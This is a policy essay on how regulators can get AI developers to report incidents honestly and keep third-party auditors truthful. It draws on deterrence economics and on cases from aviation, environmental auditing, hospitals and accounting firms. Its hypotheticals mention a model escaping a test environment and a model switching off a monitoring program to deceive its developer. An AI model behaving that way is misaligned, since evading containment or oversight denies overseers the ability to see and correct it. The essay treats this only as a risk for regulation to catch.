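Evaluators could probably see a larger share of a developer's work than the 5 per cent that nuclear inspectors see at a plant. Software can record almost everything a model does, and an evaluator can search millions of entries for signs of trouble. The developer would have to store the records in a form it could not secretly alter. Evaluators would also need to understand what they saw, since the inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were close to the evidence and still missed its meaning.

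If the developer hires the evaluators and a confidentiality agreement forbids them to contact the regulator, they may make the company safer without raising D. The law could require them to report serious breaches directly to the regulator, much as the FRONTIER Act would require outside assessors to report an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators may also grow too friendly with people they see every day, which is why the NRC limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. Rotating evaluators would also let the regulator compare what successive evaluators found at the same company and estimate, as Feinstein did, how much each one missed.

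**The authority's own staff** must be able to follow up information from the other sources. A whistleblower's message about an altered safety test is of little use if nobody at the agency can understand the test. Placing five evaluators at each of ten developers would take 50 people, a modest number by the standards of nuclear regulation. At $1 million each a year, including equipment and support, they would cost $50 million a year, as much as the developer in the example would save by concealing a single incident.

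Finding suitable staff would be harder than paying them. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Moves by people who worked on their review illustrate the competition for staff. Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball has joined OpenAI.

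## Why a severe sanction can discourage reporting

A developer usually knows more about its own incidents than any whistleblower, evaluator or inspector, so a regulator would prefer to hear about them from the developer. But a report is evidence against the firm that files it, because the regulator learns from it what went wrong, when it happened and who was in charge. If the developer could lose its licence as a result, it has a reason to keep quiet about an incident it might otherwise have reported.

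### When a firm reports itself

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) extended Becker's model of deterrence by letting offenders report themselves. An offender who reports pays a fixed penalty for certain, while one who stays silent pays a larger penalty only if the authority finds out. An offender who weighs only money reports when the fixed penalty is no higher than the larger penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught.

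For an AI developer that has had an incident, let R be everything that reporting would cost it, including penalties, lawsuits and lost customers. Concealment costs D × S × L on average, where L is the loss if the regulator discovers the concealment and imposes the sanction. The developer therefore reports when

R < D × S × L.

In the earlier example of a $300 million suspension, where D and S are both 0.5, concealment costs $75 million on average. The developer reports only if reporting costs less than that.

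A discount for reporting need not make developers careless. Suppose a developer expects to lose $75 million on average if it hides an incident, and the regulator fines it $74 million if it reports the incident. The developer then has a reason to report, and almost as much reason to prevent incidents as when it expected to hide them. The regulator gets the report and doesn't have to spend money finding out who did what. Kaplow and Shavell thought most authorities failed to use this advantage fully, because those authorities offered only modest reductions to people who had a good chance of escaping punishment altogether.

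A fine of $74 million would be too high in practice, because it leaves room for only $1 million of other costs, and bad publicity alone could cost a listed company far more. A concealed incident may also become public, and would probably do more damage if it did, but the developer can hope it stays secret. Keeping reports confidential would therefore encourage reporting with little downside, at least for incidents that customers don't need to know about to protect themselves.

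### Punishing the incident or its concealment

Now suppose the regulator suspends a model after half of the serious incidents it learns about, however it learns of them. By reporting, the developer makes sure that the regulator knows, so it expects to lose 0.5 × $300 million, or $150 million. By concealing, it expects to lose only $75 million. The saving from concealment is

(1 − D) × S × L,

which is positive whenever the chance of detection is below one. It also grows with the sanction. If the suspension cost $600 million instead of $300 million, reporting would cost $300 million and concealment $150 million, so concealment would save twice as much as before. The heavier sanction gives developers more reason to prevent incidents, but also more reason to hide the ones they fail to prevent.

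The regulator can avoid this by making concealment the ground for suspension. The table compares three rules, assuming the same even chances of detection and suspension and leaving out publicity and lawsuits.

| Rule | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The regulator may suspend a model after any serious incident | $150 million | $75 million | Conceal |
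| A reported incident brings a $74 million fine; a concealed one may bring suspension | $74 million | $75 million | Report |
| A reported incident brings no penalty; a concealed one may bring suspension | Nothing | $75 million | Report |

A developer deciding whether to report would prefer the third rule, but under that rule its only reason to prevent incidents is the harm they do to its own business. A regulator will usually want a rule between the second and the third.

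It may also want to punish the incident in every case and add a further penalty for hiding it. Let A be the average penalty for the incident once the regulator knows, and C the average extra penalty for concealment. Reporting costs A, and concealing costs D × (A + C). The developer reports when

C > A × (1 − D)/D.

If A is $20 million and D is 50 per cent, the extra penalty must average more than $20 million. If D is only 10 per cent, it must average more than $180 million. A regulator that seldom discovers incidents must either penalise the ones that developers report lightly or penalise concealment very heavily.

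Many laws already make failure to report a separate offence. Kaplow and Shavell mention hit-and-run laws, which make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident, and an American law under which people can be imprisoned for not reporting the release of a hazardous substance. California's SB 53 also penalises failure to report an incident, but not the incident itself. Its maximum fine is too low to outweigh most of what a company could lose by reporting.

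### Not looking for incidents

A developer can avoid having anything to report by not investigating. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analysed this problem for companies whose employees commit crimes. A company that monitors its staff deters some crimes but also uncovers evidence of others, and the law then punishes the company for those. A heavier penalty gives the company more reason to deter crimes but also more reason to avoid finding evidence of them, so it can lead the company to monitor its staff less.

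The Coors Brewing Company faced a similar problem when it reported its own pollution. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the company carried out an expensive review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilt beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. Coors told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that officials would never have known about without the company's review.

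An internal investigation creates evidence that a regulator could later find, such as memos, test results and employees who know what happened. Suppose an AI developer suspects that one of its models escaped from a test environment last month. If nobody investigates, the regulator has a 15 per cent chance of finding out. If engineers investigate, the chance rises to 50 per cent. The average penalty once the regulator knows is $150 million, so if the model did escape, the developer's expected penalty is $22.5 million without an investigation and $75 million with one. The developer might still investigate to prevent another escape, but doing so would add $52.5 million to that expected penalty.

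Pfaff and Sanchirico propose lower fines for firms that have looked for faults. A regulator usually can't see how hard a firm looked, but it can see how it caught the firm. In their example, a firm that investigates has a 30 per cent chance of detection, and in 70 per cent of those cases the regulator finds a revealing internal document. A firm that doesn't investigate has a 15 per cent chance, with such a document in only 20 per cent of cases. Suppose the violation does $30 million of harm, and the regulator charges $40 million when it finds a document and $240 million when it doesn't. The expected fine is then $30 million either way:

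- With an investigation: 0.21 × $40 million + 0.09 × $240 million = $30 million.
- Without one: 0.03 × $40 million + 0.12 × $240 million = $30 million.

(The article gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but under its probabilities the expected fines are equal only if the lower fine is four thirds of the harm.) Investigating no longer increases the firm's expected fine. The scheme looks odd because the firm pays less when the evidence against it is better, so a legislator might struggle to defend it in public. The regulator would also need to know how investigations affect detection across the industry, which nobody yet knows for AI.

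Another of their proposals, which is easier to apply, would have the regulator charge a firm extra for a harm it would have corrected if it had known about it, so that ignorance costs the firm money. An AI regulator could similarly impose a heavier penalty for an incident that ordinary monitoring would have caught, and could make logging and monitoring conditions of the licence. New York's rule on when the reporting period starts does not address a developer that avoids learning the facts.

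The risk is particularly high for safety tests, because a dangerous ability may stay unknown until somebody tests for it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) warns that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A law can reduce the temptation to test less by specifying which tests a developer must run, but it will probably lag behind the tests good researchers would think of.

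### Aviation's waiver for pilots who report

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

In 1975, the FAA set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports the next year. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned.

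A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or licence suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. The FAA can still record the violation. It does not waive the penalty for crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, or for a pilot it has found in violation during the previous five years.

The scheme received about 100,000 reports a year before the pandemic, so a regulator can evidently obtain a lot of information by waiving some licence suspensions. But nobody knows how many incidents pilots don't report, and the scheme has no comparison group of pilots without a waiver. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to report, since air traffic controllers often see their mistakes on radar. In the reporting condition, D is fairly high and R is close to zero.

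The waiver protects individuals, whereas a reporting duty for AI would fall mainly on companies. An AI regulator could also offer similar protection to staff. An engineer who had accidentally given a model too much access could report it to a separate body, which would pass on the technical lesson without the engineer's name. However, there are so few frontier developers that a description of the model might identify the company.

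### Self-reporting under the US Audit Policy

Since 1995 the EPA has offered companies a deal on pollution violations. Under the original terms, as Pfaff and Sanchirico set them out, the agency waived the whole "gravity" part of a fine, which reflects the seriousness of the violation, if the company met several conditions. It had to:

- find the violation through a systematic audit;
- disclose it within ten days, without prompting;
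- correct it within 60 days and prevent a repetition;
- cooperate with the agency.

The EPA could still waive 75 per cent of the gravity part of the penalty for a company that found the violation in some other way. The policy excluded repeated violations and any that had caused, or might cause, serious harm. The EPA later revised the details but continued to reduce penalties for companies that found violations, disclosed them promptly, corrected them and took steps to prevent more. Some states went further. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), a later study by Pfaff and Sanchirico, describes state laws that kept self-audit documents out of court, and proposals for complete immunity for firms that reported and corrected their violations.

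Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that companies that voluntarily reported themselves went on to improve both their regulatory compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these companies, which seemed justified given the improvement. In an earlier version of the work, abnormal events that released toxic pollution fell on average at facilities that committed to police themselves, but the evidence for improvement came only from facilities with clean past records. An AI regulator that inspected a developer less after every voluntary report could easily reduce its scrutiny of a company that had not become safer.

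Facilities chose whether to disclose, so those that did may have been improving anyway. Other results are less encouraging. Among 178 chemical plants, emissions trends were much the same afterwards for those that used the policy and those that did not, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of a reduction. There is also no clear evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to disclose, although the reporting condition implies that they should.

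Pfaff and Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that the violations companies reported were mostly minor compared with those that EPA inspectors uncovered. Their earlier article suggested that a company might confess to a lesser fault so that inspectors would leave it alone and miss a worse one. The policy's exclusion of serious harm may also have contributed, since a company with a serious violation had less to gain by reporting it. An AI law with the same exclusion would discourage reports of serious violations, which a regulator needs most.

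### Clinical trials and hospitals

American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register within a year of a trial's main completion date. In a 2020 article in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported on 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 41 per cent of the trials, and had submitted them at all for 64 per cent. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but had never done so.

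Anyone could look at the register and see which results were missing, so D was practically one and the failure was in S. The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma. It appears to have sent only a handful more over the next few years and to have imposed no fines. Two sponsors in five still met the deadline, perhaps because of habit, professional duty or concern for their reputation. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, so profit motive alone doesn't explain who missed the deadline. Many universities may have had no staff assigned to submit results.

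Hospitals have a different problem. A 2012 study by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared harm to Medicare patients with what hospital staff had entered in their incident systems. Doctors had reviewed the patients' records independently, so the inspector general could count the events that staff had left out. The systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the events. In 62 per cent, staff hadn't thought they had to report what happened. In another 25 per cent, they would normally have reported such an event but hadn't this time.

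A companion study that year found that hospitals reported only about 1 per cent of harmful events to state authorities, although state rules required them to report about 12 per cent. Hospitals' internal systems had never identified most of the events they should have reported, so the inspector general concluded that hospitals had more likely failed to recognise events than decided to withhold known ones.

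AI laws could produce the same confusion. An engineer who sees a model switch off a monitoring program has to decide whether the model deceived its developer and whether this "materially" increased the risk of a catastrophe. The threat of losing the company's licence won't make that judgement easier. Clear examples, a short form and someone to call would probably help more, and would cost very little.

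### Licence sanctions for late, false and missing reports

A regulator could reserve suspension and revocation for breaches of the reporting duty and punish incidents themselves with moderate fines. Hiding an incident would then carry a much heavier penalty than reporting one. This might also raise S, because officials can more easily justify suspending a company that lied to them than one that reported an accident. In the United States, a federal agency need not give a licence holder a chance to correct a wilful breach before suspending or revoking the licence, so a developer that deliberately hid an incident couldn't escape the sanction by reporting it after the regulator found out.

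Late reports need the mildest treatment, because a developer that has missed a deadline must still be better off reporting than staying silent. Suppose a late report costs $1 million for each day of delay, while concealment costs $75 million on average. After 75 days, the developer would have no financial reason to come forward. The regulator should therefore cap the fine for a late report well below the expected cost of concealment. It will also need the developer's logs to work out when the delay began, as the disclosures of September 2026 illustrate.

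The discount for reporting should shrink as discovery becomes more likely. Kaplow and Shavell argue similarly that criminals should get a large reduction for confessing when the police have little evidence and a small one when the police have nearly solved the case. As investigators' progress raises D, the expected sanction for concealment rises, so the regulator can impose a heavier sanction on a developer that reports and still induce it to report. A developer that knew this would have a reason to report before an investigation began.

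False reports are a better target for a licence sanction, because a regulator that trusts them may leave a dangerous model in use. But first reports of an incident are often wrong. A developer with 72 hours to write one may not know which systems its model reached. If every mistake endangered its licence, its lawyers would remove anything they couldn't prove. Developers should be able to correct an early report without penalty, and the sanction should apply only to statements they knew were false or made no serious attempt to check.

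Missing reports are the hardest case. The hospital evidence suggests that many would be missing because staff didn't recognise an incident, and suspending a licence for that would be unfair and useless. But if the regulator must prove that managers knew about the incident, developers benefit from keeping managers ignorant. A workable compromise would be to suspend the licence for knowing concealment or deliberate failure to monitor, and to fine developers for honest oversights.

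The rule still depends on detection. If the chance of detection (D) were 10 per cent instead of 50, concealment would cost $15 million on average, and a developer would keep quiet whenever reporting cost more than that. Penalising concealment instead of the incident stops a heavy penalty from discouraging reporting, but regulators still need whistleblowers and evaluators to detect concealment.

### When the report reveals a continuing danger

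Sometimes the regulator must suspend a model to protect the public, even when the developer has reported honestly. The developer loses the same sales whether officials call the suspension a punishment or a precaution, so it counts the risk of a precautionary suspension as part of R.

Suppose an honest report of a dangerous incident has a 40 per cent chance of leading to a precautionary suspension that costs the developer $300 million, an average cost of $120 million. Suppose also that the regulator has a 50 per cent chance of discovering a concealed incident (D) and would then be just as likely to suspend the licence. Reporting is less expensive than concealment only if the extra penalty for concealment averages more than $120 million per discovered case. If the regulator imposed the penalty in only half of those cases, it would have to cost the developer more than $240 million.

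A severe licence sanction is most useful for reporting when it punishes concealment, because a small fine could not outweigh the loss that a developer risks by telling the truth. Under the FRONTIER Act, a concealment would have to last many months before the daily fines matched the cost of a long emergency suspension of a leading model. The regulator can also reduce the loss from telling the truth by suspending only the dangerous feature and restoring it once the developer has fixed the fault.

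### Safe harbours

AI developers may hesitate to share information that increases their legal liability, so Kolt and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes the penalty for those who report promptly and correct the fault. They model it on safe harbours in environmental and financial regulation, and combine it with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. They also suggest removing developers' names from reports that go to competitors and outside experts, while the government keeps the full version.

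One proposal for a voluntary scheme would have developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. Like the licence, the deposit would serve as a bond, but the regulator could withhold part of it without interrupting anyone's service.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, supports a system for reporting harm from AI after release, but the safe harbours it recommends are for outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also supports protecting good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability. Protecting outsiders who look for faults is less controversial than protecting the company that caused them, and it makes silence riskier for developers by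 raising D.

The main objection to a safe harbour for developers is that it excuses negligence. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite the legal scholar David Dana, who argued in 1996 that immunity for audited violations would weaken firms' reasons to prevent and fix them. If filing a report removed all penalties, a developer could save money on testing by releasing a poorly tested model and reporting the incident after the model broke into someone's database.

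Southwest Airlines misused such a scheme. In March 2007 it told the FAA that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, using a programme that spares airlines a fine for violations they disclose. The programme required Southwest to stop the violation at once, but the disclosure gave an FAA supervisor an excuse not to act, and with the supervisor's consent the airline kept flying the aircraft for several more days. It later found cracks in some of them. After FAA whistleblowers made the case public, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

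*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) recommends high penalties, with reductions for firms that monitor, investigate and report. Even a fully cooperative firm would still pay a substantial penalty, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, which would keep most of its incentive to be careful. For an incident that did $10 million of harm and had a 50% chance of being detected, that penalty would be $20 million, well below the $75 million cost of concealment in the earlier example. For a much more harmful or better hidden incident, the remaining penalty could exceed the cost of concealment, and the regulator would have to choose between full deterrence and getting a report.

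The US Justice Department applies a similar principle to corporate crime. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, the department declines to prosecute a company that discloses its wrongdoing, cooperates fully and fixes the problem in time, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its illegal gains and compensate victims. An AI developer could likewise keep its licence after a prompt report but surrender the profit it made by cutting corners, which would make G zero.

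A good AI safe harbour would therefore protect a developer's licence from suspension or revocation as punishment, but would still allow the regulator to suspend the model as a precaution and victims to sue the developer. The risk of lawsuits would still discourage some reports. A law could reduce this effect by keeping the report itself out of court while allowing victims to prove their case with other evidence. However, victims may never learn of that evidence if the report stays secret.

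### Incidents defined by the developer's own claims

Developers can also reduce the number of incidents they have to report by influencing what counts as one. Ortega's regime defines incidents by the claims in a developer's own safety case, and he concedes that this rewards developers for making as few claims as possible. A licence sanction for failing to report would strengthen that incentive, because every additional claim would create new ways to lose the licence.

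Ortega suggests that when the government reviews each safety case, it should insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. If someone then used the model to spread malware, the event would count as an incident even if the developer had never mentioned malware. But a broad claim leaves more room for argument about whether an event weakened it, so a regulator would find it harder to prove that a developer had knowingly concealed an incident. The regulator could ask for both broad and specific claims. It could fine a developer that failed to report an event covered only by the broad claim, and suspend the licence of one that hid clear evidence against a specific claim. If the regulator also decided which specific claims every developer had to make, a developer could not protect its licence by promising less than its rivals.

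## Licensing and sanctioning the auditors

A safe harbour may persuade a developer to report more incidents, but each report is still the developer's own account. An audit duty adds an account from an independent party. In most industries, however, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors who criticise a client may lose its business, so they have a reason to write lenient reports or avoid looking too closely.

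Governments often respond by licensing auditors. An auditor that signs a false report may then lose the right to audit anyone, but this threat deters false reports only if it outweighs the auditor's wish to keep a client.

### What an auditor risks by lying

The compliance condition needs only a small change to fit an auditor. Let s be the share of its profit that comes from one client, and x the chance that this client leaves after an honest but unfavourable report. An honest report then costs the auditor x × s of its profit on average. A false report keeps the client but costs the auditor its whole business with probability D × S, where D is now the chance that the authority discovers the false report and S the chance that it then withdraws the auditor's licence. An auditor that weighs only money reports honestly when

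D × S > x × s.

If an auditor has 50 equally profitable clients, each certain to leave after an unfavourable report, it will be honest when D × S is above 2 per cent. With three such clients, D × S must be above 33 per cent. An auditor with a single client has nothing to lose by lying, since an honest unfavourable report would end its business anyway. In 1981, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo similarly argued that large audit firms have more to lose from a bad audit than small ones.

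The condition also shows why it matters who hires the auditor. If the client can't dismiss the auditor, x is zero, and even a small chance of losing the licence is enough.

### The Gujarat experiment

Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hires an audit firm, whose staff visit in three seasons to measure pollution in the factory's air and waste water, then send the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years running, and the Board could strike off any auditor that filed a false report.

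Nobody involved thought the system worked. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently selling reports without doing the measurements. The Board's staff considered the reports useless and hardly reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the Board's help. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which applied in 2009 and 2010:

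- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

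The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of these factories, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

Back-checks confirmed the complaints about the old system. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for dust in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where a made-up number would attract the least attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

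Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still reported 39 per cent of dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at factories under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This pattern makes sense because the Board seldom threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity for a reading slightly over the limit, but usually did so when a reading was more than ten times the limit. The size of the average reduction is uncertain, because it falls to between 0.11 and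 0.14 standard deviations if a few extreme readings are capped.

### Why the auditors' licences had not been enough

The Board had the power to strike off dishonest auditors before, during and after the experiment. Before the experiment, this power had not kept auditors honest, because nobody repeated their measurements, so D was close to zero. Factories could also replace an auditor that reported the truth, so x was high. The new rules changed D and x but not the formal sanction.

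Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned to them than at those that had hired them directly. The firms' honesty therefore depended on the system they were working under, so a licensing office could not have tested for it in advance. An AI regulator that carefully screened its auditors but then let developers choose and pay them might get much the same result as Gujarat did.

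The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers who did the back-checks might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. The researchers put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

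In 2015, Gujarat's Board issued new guidelines that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The auditors' work must also be double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The researchers belong to the J-PAL research network, which therefore has an interest in presenting the reform as a success.

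Back-checks would be harder for AI, because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, while two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. An AI regulator could still check the parts of an audit that have a definite answer. It could rerun a safety test on a stored copy of the model, or verify that the auditor opened the logs it claimed to have read. This would require developers to keep old versions of their models and auditors to keep their working papers.

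### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

Financial auditing has the longest record of licence sanctions against auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, about half of it for consulting. The total was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. If profits were proportional to revenue, even a 1 per cent chance of losing its licence should have been enough to keep the firm honest about Enron.

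However, Andersen's Houston office handled the Enron account. Enron was one of that office's most important clients, and the career of the partner in charge depended heavily on it. For him, s was far larger than 1 per cent. A sanction against the firm deters such a partner only if the firm watches him closely, so a regulator also needs the power to bar individuals.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed documents about the company as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to investigate it. A grand jury charged Andersen with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. The SEC's rules do not allow a convicted felon to audit public companies, so Andersen agreed to stop doing so by the end of August. Hundreds of clients had left before the verdict. Most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other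 jobs, and many joined the rivals that took over their clients. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury, but the firm had already collapsed.

The collapse left four firms that could audit the largest multinational companies. One of them, KPMG, admitted in August 2005 that it had helped wealthy clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. The offence did not involve its audits, but a conviction might still have ended its audit work. Prosecutors settled for a deferred prosecution agreement, like the one HSBC later signed. It required KPMG to pay $456 million, give up part of its tax business and accept an outside monitor. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. A judge dismissed the charge in January 2007.

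The two cases differ in other ways, including KPMG's confession and cooperation, but Andersen's end had made the next closure more disruptive for everyone else. Removing one of five large auditors adds an average of 25 per cent to the work of the rest and leaves clients with less choice, so S is lower for the next offender.

### ChuoAoyama and PwC's mainland China firm

Japan used a milder sanction. In 2004 the cosmetics company Kanebo revealed a huge accounting fraud, and the Financial Services Agency blamed Kanebo's auditor, ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of PwC and one of the country's four largest audit firms. In May 2006 the agency ordered ChuoAoyama to stop its legally required audits for two months. It chose July and August, when most Japanese companies had already finished their annual accounts, so relatively few clients needed an auditor's signature.

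ChuoAoyama lost much more than two months' fees because of the suspension. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, found that about a quarter of its clients left afterwards, and that larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave. They attribute this to reputation. Investors in Japan rarely sue auditors, so clients weren't leaving for fear that a weakened firm couldn't pay damages. Some large companies may have left simply because even a short gap in their audit would be hard to manage and they could easily find another big auditor.

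PwC set up a second Japanese firm that took some of the staff and clients. ChuoAoyama changed its name to Misuzu, was caught up in another client's accounting scandal and closed in July 2007. Many of its accountants carried on auditing elsewhere. Murase, Numata and Takeda found in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors* that the clients with the most reason to worry about their reputations tended to leave Misuzu. The suspension probably started the decline, but the competing PwC firm and the later scandal make it impossible to say how much of the collapse the suspension caused.

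In September 2024, China imposed a longer suspension on PwC's mainland firm, which had approved the accounts of Evergrande's main property business. Regulators said the business had overstated its revenue by about $80 billion over two years. The Ministry of Finance barred the firm from signing audits for six months and ordered it to close its Guangzhou branch. The ministry and the securities regulator also took about $62 million in fines and confiscated fees. Dozens of clients, including Bank of China, had already left. Under Chinese rules, state-owned and listed companies should be very cautious about hiring an auditor that regulators have recently punished, so the loss of clients was partly a result of official policy. The firm survived and could sign audits again in March 2025.

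These suspensions suggest that temporary sanctions are unusually powerful against auditors. A chatbot is still useful after a suspension, but an auditor's signature has value only if investors trust it. A regulator that wants to deter an auditor without destroying it may therefore need only a very short suspension, and it can't control the effect precisely, as ChuoAoyama's collapse shows.

### BF Borgers

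BF Borgers was a small Colorado accounting firm with many public clients, most of them small companies. The best known was Trump Media & Technology Group. In May 2024 the SEC accused the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, of deliberately failing to follow auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 company filings. Staff had copied documents from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and the SEC immediately and permanently barred both.

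The clients had to find another auditor at once, and some had to pay for a second audit of accounts that BF Borgers had already approved. Many were small, risky companies that established auditors did not want, and some missed their filing deadlines.

| Auditor | Sanction | What happened to the auditor | What happened to its clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arthur Andersen, 2002 | Criminal conviction that ended its public audits | Collapsed | Moved to other firms, many before the verdict |
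| KPMG, 2005 | Deferred prosecution, $456 million, outside monitor | Survived | Could keep their auditor |
| ChuoAoyama, 2006 | Two-month suspension | Closed in 2007 | About a quarter left after the suspension |
| PwC's mainland China firm, 2024 | Six-month suspension, about $62 million | Survived in a smaller form | Dozens left, many before the suspension |
| BF Borgers, 2024 | Permanent bar, $14 million including the owner's share | Lost its public audit business | Had to replace it immediately |

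Officials permanently barred BF Borgers with little hesitation but approached KPMG with great care. Yet the small firm's clients arguably had the harder time, because a penny-stock company may not find another auditor, whereas other large firms will compete for a bank that leaves PwC. Regulators seem to worry more about how many large auditors remain than about the trouble a particular client will have.

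A regulator that is certain to act on violations once it knows of them can still take years to detect them, as happened with the small audit firm BF Borgers. The filings in the SEC's case covered two and a half years, and the firm was on the official register of auditors the whole time.

### California's registry of auditors

California is the first state to set up a system for AI auditors. Its registration act, AB 1405, became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Ramos reports that the act creates a state registry of AI auditors and that a companion act, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law. The governor's office described the two acts as the country's first standards for independent AI audits.

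Legislators changed AB 1405 considerably before it reached the governor, but the 2025 versions show what its sponsors intended. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a process for enrolling auditors through the Government Operations Agency and minimum standards for AI audits. The California State Assembly's *AB 1405* defines a "covered audit" as one that another state law requires an independent auditor to carry out. The standards were meant for those audits and would not have required any new ones. SB 53 does not require frontier developers to be audited, so under that definition the registry would not have affected them until the legislature added an audit requirement.

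Members of the public could report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. This would help most when the person reporting works for the auditor or its client, because outsiders seldom see how an auditor reached its conclusions. The agency expected the programme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors enrolled and their fees covered that cost, each would pay an average of $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a small evaluation group could hardly afford.

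The registry would work as a licence only if the state could strike auditors off and so bar them from the required audits.

Illinois already has an audit duty to which such rules could apply. Its annual audits of large frontier developers begin in January 2028.

### The verification organisations in the federal bills

Two federal proposals would create an explicit licence for auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation license "independent verification organizations". Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one to judge whether the developer's safety framework was good enough and check that the developer followed it. The center could revoke a licence for serious failures of independence,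 obsolete methods or non-compliance. It would have $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for all its work, plus fees from the verification organisations and the large developers.

The FRONTIER Act divides audit work into two kinds, and auditors would need no licence for the yearly compliance audit required of every large developer. The developer picks an outside firm with relevant expertise. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules exclude the crudest conflicts of interest, but the auditor still has the usual reason to please the developer, which can hire another firm the following year.

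The very largest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation, and here the text in the U.S. House of Representatives is much stricter. An applicant must prove its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find every element of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding that:

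- the plan was materially misleading, or the organisation had seriously departed from it;
- a change had compromised its independence;
- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- it had broken its duties under the Act;
- a model it had verified did not keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

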